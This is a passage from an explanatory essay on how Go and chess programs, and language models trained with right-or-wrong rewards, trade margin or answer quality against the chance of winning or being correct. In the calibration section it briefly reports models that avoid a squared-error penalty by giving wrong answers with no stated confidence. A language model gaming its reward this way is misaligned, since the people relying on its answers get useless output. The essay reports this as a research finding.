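| 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| 10 minutes | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

So a program that tried to win by more also won more often. But Baudiš warns that matches between two versions of the same program often exaggerate improvements. Against GNU Go, the share of games Pachi won rose only from 27.3 to 29 percent, which is within the margin of error. The gain also depended on how Pachi set the komi. When it used the average score of its rollouts instead of its winning rate, it won only 46 percent of games against ordinary Pachi.

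In handicap games of up to six stones against GNU Go, both the simple formula and the winning-rate version clearly helped when Pachi received the stones, but only the winning-rate version helped when Pachi gave them. Dynamic komi probably didn't solve the whole problem, because GNU Go on its weakest setting made better use of handicap stones than Pachi did. The two results are hard to compare, though, since GNU Go was playing against a stronger setting of itself.

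Imaginary komi can also make a program too willing to take risks. In the earlier logistic-curve example, a player who leads by 4.5 points lowers the chance of winning by starting a fight that will gain or lose 4 points. If the program subtracts 4.5 points from its own score, its chance of winning appears to be 50 percent with or without the fight, so it has no reason to avoid fighting. If it subtracts 5.5 points, quiet play appears to win 27 percent of the time and the fight 48 percent, so it starts the fight. Pachi's target of 45 to 50 percent makes it play as if it were slightly behind. Since Pachi still won more than half of its games against the ordinary version, the benefit of telling moves apart seems to have outweighed the extra risk.

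### Pachi's score tie-breaker

Pachi also reserves a small part of each rollout's value for the score, a method that came from another open-source program, Fuego. The value runs from 0 to 1:

value = 0.92 × result + 0.04 + 0.04 × (score/40)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the formula caps the score at 40 points in either direction. A half-point win is worth 0.9605, a win by 20.5 points is worth 0.9805, and a half-point loss is worth 0.0395.

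If two moves win every rollout, the score decides between them. But the formula does more than break ties, because the search averages these values. Suppose that Pachi can either win by half a point for certain or try to win by 20.5 points, with a probability q of losing by half a point instead. The gamble has the higher average value if

(1 − q) × 0.9805 + q × 0.0395 > 0.9605

which is true when q is below 2.1 percent. An agent that maximised its expected margin would accept a risk of up to 95 percent.

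Such a small weight gives the program only a weak preference for points. In the example with a 30-point lead, the score term adds only about a fifth to the difference that the lost wins make between the two moves. It matters most late in the game, when the rollouts of both moves almost always win. Baudiš reports no separate test of the tie-breaker's effect on strength. He suggests that varying its weight, for example with the move number or the number of stones still in danger, might improve both Pachi's results and the look of its moves.

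### Value networks for more than one komi

A program that uses rollouts can apply any komi to the final score. AlphaGo's value network worked only for a komi of 7.5, so using a different komi required training another network.

A one-point difference between the komi used in training and the komi used in a game occasionally mattered. In 2017 DeepZenGo, a version of Zen with a value network trained for a komi of 7.5, lost to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting in a tournament with a komi of 6.5. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, cite this as a game whose result was affected by the difference. One of DeepZenGo's developers suggested running its rollouts with a komi of 5.5, so that the average of the rollouts and the network's values would roughly correspond to a komi of 6.5.

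Wu and colleagues built a network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5 in steps of one point. A single finished game provides a target for every output. If Black finishes three points ahead on the board, Black has won at every komi below 3 and lost at every komi above it. The team generated 30 million self-play games for training and played each one until every point on the board had a clear owner. They also trained a version of the network to predict the owner of each point.

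In one position from a game that Black finished three points ahead before komi, the network estimated Black's chance of winning at 60 percent with a komi of 2.5, 51 percent at 3.5 and 4.5, 42 percent at 5.5, and 34 percent at 7.5. Komi values such as 3.5 and 4.5 pair up because the difference in area is nearly always odd. The estimated score is the komi at which Black's chance crosses 50 percent, which was five points here. Near the end of human games, the estimate was within three points of the final score about 75 percent of the time.

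The team put the networks into their program, CGI, and played 500 games between each pair of versions, with a komi of 7.5 and one second per move. The version that predicted both ownership and results for many komi values won 67.6 percent of its games against the version that predicted only a single value. Against the same opponent, the version that predicted results for many komi values without ownership won 60.4 percent, and the version that predicted ownership and a single value won about as often. The margins of error were about four percentage points, so each addition probably helped.

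Wu and colleagues then used the 41 outputs for dynamic komi. Before each move, CGI looks for the komi closest to the real one that would bring its winning probability to between 45 and 55 percent. It estimates that probability by averaging the estimates from its rollouts and its network. It shifts the komi only part of the way from the real value to the one it found. In the opening the shift is almost the whole way, at move 162 about half, and at move 250 about an eighth. By the end of the game CGI is playing with nearly the real komi, which limits the risk of losing a narrow win by gambling.

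They tested this as White against an early version of CGI, with 250 games for each handicap.

| Handicap | Games won without dynamic komi | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

(A one-stone handicap gives Black no extra stones, only the first move with a komi of 0.5.) Most of these differences are uncertain individually, but over all 1,000 games in each column the winning rate rose from 41.3 to 49.3 percent, an increase of about four standard errors. In even games it rose from 80.8 to 83.2 percent, which could easily be chance.

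Pachi's method of changing the komi one point at a time gave no improvement here. Wu and colleagues explain that the network's winning probability changes much faster with komi than the winning probability from rollouts, so one-point steps couldn't keep up. In handicap games, CGI did about as well when it set the komi from the rollouts' average score as it did with the new method, although setting the komi this way had made Pachi weaker in even games.

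### SAI's curve

Morandin and colleagues doubt that one game can reliably train 41 different winning probabilities. One reason for doubt is that the players choose their moves for one particular komi. If Black is 25 points ahead on the board and komi is 7.5, Black can give up some points and still win. At a komi of 27.5, Black would be behind and would have to fight for them. The final score of a game played at 7.5 is therefore a poor guide to who would have won at 27.5.

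SAI uses a single logistic curve for every komi:

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is the expected difference in points on the board, k is the komi from the point of view of the player to move, and β is the steepness of the curve, which shows how certain that difference is. x is the number of imaginary bonus points. At x = 0 the formula gives the chance of winning the actual game, and at x = −10 it gives the chance of winning by more than ten points. The network outputs only α and β.

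Results at a single komi can't determine both the expected margin and the steepness. A winning probability of 88 percent fits a margin of 2 points with a steepness of 1, but also a margin of 10 points with a steepness of 0.2. To separate the two, SAI branches some of its self-play games. Each position has a 2 percent chance of starting a branch. The program then changes the komi to match its current estimate of α, which makes the position roughly even, and plays a new game from there. A position that was 20 points better for Black can become the start of a close game, in which both sides choose their moves for the new komi. In the 9×9 training, SAI played one branch for every two complete games. The complete games also used a range of komi values.

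In earlier experiments on a 7×7 board, the team could not accurately estimate both numbers without branching. With branching, the predicted score in finished and nearly finished positions was typically within half a point of the actual score. The networks learned this even though each game's result still recorded only who had won at one komi.

Two settings, λ and μ, control how strongly the search favours points. Each runs from 0 to 1 and marks a place on the curve. A setting of 0 marks the real komi, 1 marks the imaginary komi that would make the game even, and 0.5 marks the komi at which the winning probability is halfway between its real value and 50 percent. For each new position in the search, SAI averages the winning probability over all the bonus points between the two places. It fixes this interval at an earlier position in the tree so that it compares all moves on the same part of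 the curve.

The effect is clearest when a player who leads by 10.5 points, on a curve with a steepness of 1, considers a move that gives up two points.

| λ | μ | Bonus points averaged over | Value if the player keeps the points | Value after giving up two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 only | 99.997% | 99.980% | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −9.4 to 0 | 96.9% | 86.8% | 10.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −10.5 to 0 | 93.4% | 79.7% | 13.7 |
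| 1 | 1 | −10.5 only | 50% | 11.9% | 38.1 |

With both settings at 0, SAI maximises its chance of winning, as AlphaGo does. With both at 1, it treats every position as even and plays for every point. The settings in between include the real komi in the average, so a move that endangers the actual win is still rated lower.

### What the extra points cost SAI

Morandin and colleagues tested these settings on a 9×9 board with their three strongest networks. W1 was the strongest of the three weaker opponent networks, so it was a harder test than W3, the opponent in the blind assessment. The table shows the three strong networks' average results when playing White against W1.

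| λ | μ | Games won | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.2% | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 88.0% | 11.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 85.0% | 14.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 68.7% | 15.6 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 59.7% | 18.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 52.5% | 18.7 |

The most score-seeking setting raised the average winning margin by 9.5 points but lowered the winning rate from 90.2 to 52.5 percent. Setting λ = 1 and μ = 0 achieved more than half of that gain in margin and lowered the winning rate by only about five percentage points. Gaining the remaining 4.4 points of margin lowered the winning rate by another 32.5 percentage points.

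These averages leave out the games that SAI lost, which makes the riskier settings look better than they were. A gamble that turns some narrow wins into big ones and others into losses raises the average winning margin in two ways, because the big wins count for more and the lost games are no longer counted as narrow wins. If every loss counted as zero, the setting with λ = 1 and μ = 0 would average about 12.2 points per game and the most extreme setting about 9.8. Actual losses have negative margins, and the extreme setting lost far more games, so it probably failed to maximise even the average margin.

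Against the much weaker W3, the extreme setting did better at collecting points. White still won 80.8 percent of its games, down from 97.2, and its average winning margin rose from 7.5 to 31.2 points. Because a weak opponent punishes fewer of the risks, the right balance between points and safety depends on the opponent, and SAI's curve contains no information about the opponent.

The damage was worse for Black. In self-play, Black won 30 percent of games with the ordinary objective and 0.5 percent with both settings at 1. Black usually starts slightly behind at a komi of 7.5 on this board. For a player who is behind, making the game look even means adding imaginary points to its own score, and the search can then accept a position that loses by a little.

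One remedy is to switch the setting on only when the program is ahead. Morandin and colleagues tested this by having each network play itself, with thresholds of 50 and 70 percent for the estimated chance of winning. The table shows the results for λ = 1 and μ = 0.5.

| When the setting was on | Black's wins | Black's winning margin | White's wins | White's winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 11.1 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
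| Always | 0.8% | too few wins | 50.8% | 16.5 |
| Above 50% | 26.8% | 15.2 | 52.5% | 22.2 |
| Above 70% | 28.7% | 17.0 | 60.0% | 17.1 |

Black regained nearly all the wins it had lost and still won by several points more than with the ordinary objective. White regained fewer, presumably because it was ahead in most games and the setting was on most of the time. With the milder setting of λ = 1 and μ = 0 and a threshold of 70 percent, White won 64.3 percent of games, and its winning margin was 6.4 points larger than with the ordinary objective.

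The switch also worked against W3. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, Black's winning rate rose from 70.2 percent with the setting always on to 91.3 percent with a threshold of 50 percent, and its average winning margin rose too. The team didn't test thresholds against W1 or with both settings at 1, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 90.2 to 52.5 percent a threshold would have prevented.

Switching the setting off when behind isn't always best, either. The team gave W3 two handicap stones and set komi at 6.5, which put its stronger opponents at a severe disadvantage on a 9×9 board. Two of the three strong networks won less than 5 percent of these games with the ordinary objective. With λ = 0.5, which gave them imaginary bonus points, they won 12 and 22.5 percent. The third network showed no noticeable change, and results with other large handicaps were inconsistent. Like dynamic komi, the bonus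 may have helped by making the networks play solidly until the weaker opponent made a mistake.

### KataGo's score utility

KataGo adds a term for points directly to its objective. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* gives two reasons for this: it makes the program more useful for analysing human games, and it improves handicap play. For a final score x, the utility is

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

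The first term is the win-lose reward, and the second is the score utility, weighted by the constant c. The width of the board is b, and x₀ is the score at the centre of the curve. The arctangent rises steeply near x₀ and flattens far from it, so the score utility stays between −c and +c.

KataGo's search maximises the expected value of this sum. The first term comes from the network's estimated chance of winning. For the second, the network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the final score. KataGo assumes the scores follow a bell curve and looks up the expected score utility in a precomputed table.

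For a 19×19 board with c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, the values are as follows.

| Final score | Win-lose term | Score utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.008 | −1.008 |
| +0.5 | +1 | +0.008 | +1.008 |
| +20.5 | +1 | +0.262 | +1.262 |

Winning by 20 more points adds about 0.25, while turning a half-point win into a half-point loss costs about 2.02. Suppose KataGo can take a certain half-point win or try for a 20.5-point win with a probability q of losing by half a point. It prefers the gamble if

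(1 − q) × 1.262 − q × 1.008 > 1.008

which gives q < 0.254/2.270, or about 11 percent. KataGo's objective therefore allows about five times as much risk as Pachi's for the same 20 points. It would still choose the quiet move A over the fight B in the earlier example, with a utility of about 0.91 against 0.78, because B wins 15 percentage points less often.

The 11 percent limit depends on c and x₀. KataGo's main training run used a c of 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that, and the lower value reduces the limit to about 9 percent. With c = 0.5 and x₀ at 10.5, halfway between the two winning scores, the limit is about 13 percent.

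Because the curve flattens, the program gains little from pursuing unlikely, very large wins. Starting from a score of x₀, a certain gain of two points adds 0.033 to the utility. A 2 percent chance of gaining 100 points has the same expected gain in points but adds only 0.009. The curve also limits the effect of large, unlikely losses of points, which could otherwise make the program too cautious about the score. Averaging raw scores, as the early version of Crazy Stone did, limits neither effect.

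A fixed curve would flatten out as the win-lose reward does, but at larger leads. If x₀ stayed at zero, two more points would add just 0.003 to the utility of a player who led by 60. KataGo avoids this by moving x₀ to the network's predicted score at the start of each search, so the next two points are again worth 0.033, however large the lead. At a lead of 10.5 points on the logistic curve, two more points change the expected win-lose reward by only 0.00035, about a hundredth as much. Moving x₀ should therefore make KataGo much less likely to give up points that barely affect its chance of winning, provided that it can predict the score accurately enough to detect the loss.

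Moving the centre, however, means that the program's preferences between final scores change during the game. After it gains 20 points, the next few become as valuable as the first few were, so it can accept another small risk to get them. These risks could add up to more than the program would have accepted in one step.

KataGo, which was trained with the score utility, won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's method. Both programs used equal amounts of search, and KataGo had used about a fiftieth of the training computation. A program can therefore value points and still reach superhuman strength. Valuing points may still have made KataGo weaker than it would otherwise have been. The match can't settle this because KataGo differed from ELF in many other ways, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* doesn't report a run that removed only the score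 utility.

### KataGo in handicap games

KataGo also trains on handicap games. Its network receives the komi as an input, and most self-play games use a komi within a few points of 7. In 5 percent of games the komi varies much more widely. Another 5 percent are handicap games, in which Black gets up to three free moves on a full-sized board. In 90 percent of those, KataGo adjusts the komi to compensate White. The network therefore learns to evaluate positions with extra stones, and the compensated games stay close enough for the result to depend on good play.

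In self-play, the two sides are still roughly equal in strength, which isn't true of a real handicap game. KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, contains an option to correct for this. By default, KataGo infers from an unusual handicap or komi that its opponent is stronger or weaker, and shifts its estimates of both the winning probability and the score to favour safer or more aggressive play. The comments in the file say that this greatly improves handicap strength, but give no test results. Judging by its name, the setting measures the difference in strength in doublings of search, with a limit of 0.045 doublings for each point of the opponent's lead. If the handicap were worth 30 points, KataGo could assume that it searched up to about 2.5 times as much as its opponent.

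Unlike dynamic komi, which changes what counts as a win, KataGo's option changes the assumption about how well the opponent will play. Because this allows for the opponent's mistakes, a program that gives a large handicap can have a realistic chance of winning the actual game. KataGo doesn't apply this correction when analysing games, so that the analysis stays unbiased.

Other options in the file show that winning remains the main goal. KataGo resigns when the win-lose part of its utility stays below −0.9 (a 5 percent chance of winning) for three turns. It resigns even if it is only a few points behind, unless the user sets a minimum difference in score. Once its estimated chance of winning passes 95 percent, the example settings cut its search to 40 percent of the normal amount so that people don't have to wait. With less search, it could miss some of the points that the score utility rewards.

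The settings in this file date from May 2024, and the weights of 0.5 and 0.4 come from a training run described in 2020. KataGo has changed considerably since then. In August 2026 KaTrain, a program for playing and reviewing Go games, moved to KataGo 1.18.1. The calculations above therefore illustrate the published method but may not match the exact risk limits of a current release. KataGo's developers say on their website that it can play handicap games "reasonably".

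### Predicting the score and valuing it

A program can predict the score, which might help it estimate who will win, and still choose moves only by their chance of winning. SAI does this when λ and μ are both 0. Wu and colleagues' program apparently did the same when it won 67.6 percent of its games in a match, since that test compared the value networks at the ordinary komi. Its success is evidence that learning about the score makes a program stronger, but not that the program should prefer larger wins.

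KataGo's network learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board. To measure how much this helps, its developer spent about two days training a version without either prediction. After the same amount of self-play computation, that version was 190 rating points weaker than the main run. The main run had reached that version's strength 1.65 times faster.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* attributes the difference to the amount of information in each result. When a program misjudges one corner and loses the game, the network can learn from a win-lose target only that its evaluation of the whole board was wrong. The ownership target also locates the error in that corner, so the network can correct it from fewer games, even if the program gets no reward for winning by more.

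The factor of 1.65 therefore measures the combined benefit of predicting ownership and score, and doesn't separate out the effect of the score utility. The utility needs the predicted score, so it could hardly have worked normally in a run that had no score target, and the paper doesn't say how that run handled it. Measuring the utility's own effect would require two runs that keep all the predictions and are identical except that one sets c to zero.

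## Does the same indifference appear where there is no score?

In a game without points, a win-lose reward is the same for a quick win as for a slow one, so an agent that maximises its chance of winning should be indifferent to how long the win takes, much as AlphaGo was to its margin. A small game that a computer can play perfectly allows a direct test of this.

### Two kings on a narrow board

Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, tested AlphaZero's method on an exercise based on chess endgames. The board is three squares wide and nine long. Each player has only a king, which starts on the player's own back row and moves one square in any direction. A player wins by capturing the other king or by reaching the opposite back row. One side can force a win from each of the nine starting positions, but imperfect players can end up in a standoff,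 so the game is a draw after 180 plies. (A ply is one move by one player.)

In one position, one move wins in 11 plies, another in 15, and all the others lose. The plain win-lose reward is +1 for either win. Schmidt and colleagues compared it with a hand-tuned reward that falls linearly from +1 for an instant win to 0 for a game that times out. On that scale, the two wins are worth 0.94 and 0.92. They also tried two rewards based on rank.

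After every 25 games of self-play, each agent played an 18-game match against a perfect player, with two games from each starting position. Schmidt and colleagues scored the matches with the hand-tuned reward and reported each agent's shortfall from perfect play as demerits. An agent that played perfectly would get none, and one that lost every game instantly would get 18.

Agents trained on the plain reward were slow to stop timing out against the perfect player. They kept choosing moves that preserved a theoretical win but delayed it until the 180 plies ran out. An agent doing this had about 5 demerits. If a typical win takes 20 plies, letting a won game time out adds 0.89 demerits, so 5 demerits would mean five or six wasted wins. The agent could have won nine games in each match, assuming it played each side once from every starting position.

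Indifference can't fully explain the timeouts, because even the plain reward values a draw at 0 and a win at +1. Each delaying move is harmless by itself, and only a long series of them turns a win into a draw. A self-play opponent, unlike a perfect one, may blunder before that happens, so the agent has less reason to learn that delaying is dangerous.

Losing positions are a better test because a loss is worth −1 no matter how long it takes. Even at the end of training, the plain-reward agents did not delay losing as long as they could have, so they never reached zero demerits.

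### Ranking outcomes

Agents trained on the hand-tuned reward soon played perfectly, though they had an advantage because the matches were scored with the same reward. The drawback of this reward is that someone has to decide how much a faster win is worth.

Schmidt and colleagues' alternative needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst: quick wins, slow wins, draws, slow losses, quick losses. After each game, the training software calculates the fraction f of recent games that had a worse outcome for the same side, and sets the reward to 2f − 1. A win that beats 80 percent of recent outcomes gets a reward of 0.6. As the agent improves, the same win may beat fewer recent outcomes and get a smaller reward.

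Because the rewards keep changing, the network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss instead of the rewards themselves. It also predicts how many plies remain if the game ends in a win or a loss. The search uses the current rankings to convert these predictions into a value.

Ranking has a weakness when the agent can't be sure of winning. Suppose one side's 100 most recent games include 50 wins and 50 losses, all of different lengths. The slowest win ranks just above the slowest loss, so their rewards are almost equal. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also tried adding a bonus for winning. This version treats each game as half of an imaginary two-game match, paired in turn with every other recent game. A player who wins both halves gets a full point, but one who wins only by being faster gets α points, which they set to 0.5.

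| Outcome | Rank reward | Rank reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest win | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| Slowest win | +0.01 | +0.25 |
| Slowest loss | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Fastest loss | −1.00 | −0.75 |

An agent maximising the rank reward would give up a guaranteed slowest win to gamble on the fastest one, even if the gamble carried a 98 percent risk of the slowest loss. With the bonus, it would accept a risk of just under 50 percent. In the earlier example of a gamble for 20 points, KataGo would accept a risk of at most about 11 percent.

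This weakness doesn't show up in the two-kings game, because a perfect player can win as fast as possible without any risk. In a game that the agent can't play perfectly, the size of the bonus would matter much more. The agent trained on rank alone started slowly, since all outcomes had the same reward until it had played some games, but then quickly learned to play well. The agent with the bonus learned faster at first, then stalled for a while before improving again. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using ranked margins in Go but had not tried it.

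### Leela Chess Zero's delayed wins

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source chess program adapted from Leela Zero. It values a position by its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, so a draw counts as 0. Chess has its own time limit, the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

In May 2020 Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess engine OliThink, reported in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, that Lc0 gave up pieces for nothing in won endgames and played properly only when it risked a draw under the fifty-move rule. He posted a game against Stockfish, another leading engine, that he considered won from move 40, but Lc0 did not give checkmate until move 192.

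Near the end, Lc0 promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a more powerful queen. Eight moves later, it moved that rook away from the knight it was protecting, and the black king took the knight. A king and rook can always force mate against a bare king within 16 moves, but Lc0 took 49. It had only one more move before Stockfish could have claimed a draw.

This fits the saturation explanation for Go. While the deadline is far away, nearly every move leaves the chance of winning close to 1. As the deadline approaches, a wasted move can turn the win into a draw, so the chance of winning varies enough between moves for the search to detect the difference.

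Other strange endgame play had a different cause. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a version of Lc0 that could look up some positions in endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play. Lc0 might estimate its chance of winning at 99 percent with seven pieces on the board, then give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, which raised the estimate to 100 percent. That estimate assumed perfect play, but Lc0 could consult the tables only immediately after a capture or pawn move, so it then had to find the win by itself and often failed. Lc0 gave up the material because it preferred the position with the higher estimate, not because it was indifferent between the two.

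Measuring only whether a program keeps its wins can miss how long it takes to finish them. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked a later version of Lc0 against tablebases for endings with three or four pieces. With a strong network and 400 search passes per move, it made 714 mistakes in about 20.7 million positions. It made none in the 24,692 positions with a king and rook against a king, the ending in Brausch's game. But Haque and colleagues counted any move that preserved the theoretical result as correct, however slow, so a program could get a perfect score and still shuffle its pieces until the fifty-move rule ended the game. They left measuring how often this happens to future work.

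### Predicting the number of moves left

In May 2020, the Leela Chess Zero project added an output, called the moves left head, to its network to predict how much longer the game will last. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists its possible uses, including making the search take shorter routes to a win, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'". The developers also hoped that using it in self-play would teach the network to avoid shuffling even when a later search didn't use the prediction.

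Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) gives a bonus in its search to moves that shorten a win or lengthen a loss. According to its *Engine parameters*, the bonus applies only when the program's value for the position is above 0.80 or below −0.80. With no chance of a draw, 0.80 means a 90 percent chance of winning. The default maximum bonus is 0.03, equal to the gain in value from moving 3 percentage points of probability from draws to wins. Lc0 can therefore choose a move with a slightly higher risk of a draw to finish sooner, but game length has little effect on its choice while the result is in doubt.

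An early demonstration used a much stronger preference for quick wins. In *Lc0 soon to support chess960?*, Pfannschmidt recommended a maximum bonus of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 for a small test network. He said the program would favour the quickest win whenever possible and that users would probably see much less shuffling. Such a large bonus could make the program take serious risks to win faster, and he suggested trying the network against weaker opponents.

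The evidence for the moves left head's effect is informal. In *Lc0 Game Length*, another TalkChess thread, Brian Richardson wrote that the head tended to reduce Lc0's "trolling" in endgames but didn't appear to make it stronger. On Lc0's mailing list in 2021, a member regretted that the project lacked the experiments to determine whether the head had helped.

That discussion began when Smith (2021), in *KataGo*, compared trolling in chess to slack play in Go. He suggested rewarding Lc0 for winning with more material, as KataGo's score utility rewards extra points. Another member objected that more territory never hurts a Go player's chances, but a chess player can have more pieces and still lose. Rewarding speed avoids that problem, though the same member warned that it would be worth little if it lowered the chance of winning.

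### Right-or-wrong rewards for language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often learn mathematics and similar subjects from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

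A = (r − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

If six of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and every wrong one −1.73. A correct answer of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) has the same advantage as one of 5,000. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards.

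*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls such groups silent and gives their probability as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and G is the number of answers. With eight answers, the probability is under 1 percent when p is 0.5, 43 percent when p is 0.9, and 92 percent when p is 0.99. As in Go, the model learns less from the reward as success becomes nearly certain.

The signal fades somewhat differently, however. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the strength of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct, 0.33 when seven are, and 0 when all are. A rare wrong answer therefore still has a substantial effect when it is sampled. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is 0.

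Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates. On such problems, the model's original behaviour influences training much as the policy network's prior influences a Go program's choice between tied winning moves.

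In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to reward some correct answers more than others. They first gave the model partial credit for solving steps of hard problems. They then replaced the reward of 1 for a correct answer with a quality score, based on the number of reasoning steps and another model's labels for each step. Wrong answers still earned 0. The table shows average accuracy and answer length on four mathematics and science tests, for two sets of training problems.

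| Training | DAPO-Math: accuracy | Tokens | Big-Math: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.5% | 5,727 | 40.5% | 5,727 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 55.8% | 6,936 | 53.6% | 8,228 |
| Partial credit only | 65.9% | 6,948 | 62.4% | 6,245 |
| Partial credit, then quality | 66.4% | 5,815 | 64.8% | 5,994 |

The right-or-wrong reward made answers longer, but some of the extra reasoning may have helped the model answer more questions correctly. On DAPO-Math, adding the quality score shortened answers by 16 percent without lowering accuracy, so the removed tokens were mostly unnecessary. On Big-Math, most of the reduction in length came from the partial credit, before the quality score had any effect.

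Rewarding quality can conflict with correctness, just as rewarding points can conflict with winning. The expected reward becomes the chance of being correct multiplied by the average quality of the correct answers. A strategy that is correct 95 percent of the time with an average quality of 0.4 earns 0.38, while a less accurate one that is correct 80 percent of the time with an average quality of 0.6 earns more, 0.48. Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures show no sign of overall harm from this conflict.

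### Adding a term for calibration

A right-or-wrong reward also ignores how confident the model says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and trained it on the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the average penalty is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true chance.

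This is the squared error that trains AlphaGo Zero's value network to estimate the chance of winning, but on a different scale. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward does not train a language model's stated confidence this way.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model would often be uncertain. They also trained it separately on mathematics. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is best.

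| | Original model | Right-or-wrong reward | With calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics: calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The added term greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy on the training tasks by at most one percentage point. The model also reasoned about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could explain part of the gain. But prompting the model trained on the plain reward to reason this way lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the new model had an error of 0.09 without such reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. The new model's calibration error on unfamiliar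 datasets was 0.21, which is still large.

Replacing the correctness reward with the squared-error penalty would have been a mistake, because a model can avoid nearly all of the penalty by giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes models trained this way. On two parts of the test set, their accuracy was 0.00 and 0.01 percent, with a calibration error of 0.005.

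Overconfidence can also arise without indifference. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discusses models that assign a probability to each of several options. Rewarding these models with 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one should make them overconfident. Suppose one option is correct 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. A model that picks them with those probabilities is right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but one that always picks the first is right 70 percent. If the model's confidence in an option is the probability that it picks it, the reward pushes its confidence in the first option towards 1.

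### No opponent and no tree search

A language model answering a question usually has no opponent. When a Go program gives up points, its opponent gains them and may later overturn the result. Extra sentences in a correct answer take time and computing power, but nobody can use them to make the answer wrong. They can still make it fail, for example by introducing an error or exceeding the length limit. Liu and colleagues counted answers cut off by the limit as incorrect.

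Language models also usually generate an answer directly, without a tree search that compares the value of each continuation. Adjusting the search can change how SAI and Lc0 treat points or speed, without retraining the network. A language model's preference normally has to come from training or instructions in the prompt. Damani and colleagues did find one use for calibrated confidence after training. They sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.

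## Is the reward mistaken, or the expectation that a strong player wins by a lot?

AlphaGo's reward for a win is the same whatever the margin. Whether that is a mistake depends on what people want from a Go program, and they have wanted different things.

### The reward is right and the expectation is wrong

A half-point win is a full win under the rules, and Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo to win. If the reward is correct, spectators were judging AlphaGo by a habit of human play. People can't estimate a winning probability to the nearest percentage point, but they can count territory. Because a bigger lead usually makes a win safer, they come to treat the lead as a goal in its own right. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, one of AlphaGo's developers said the program had challenged people to think more holistically, "rather than in terms of local contributions to the score".

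The best reply is that the human habit protects against misjudgements like the ones that, as lightvector recalls, made Zen lose games. Spare points are useful until someone builds a value network that doesn't make such misjudgements.

The rules also determine only who wins, and players may want more than that. If they bet a dollar a point, as in Chen's example, a program with AlphaGo's reward would give up money by conceding points it didn't need to win.

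### The reward is wrong for other purposes

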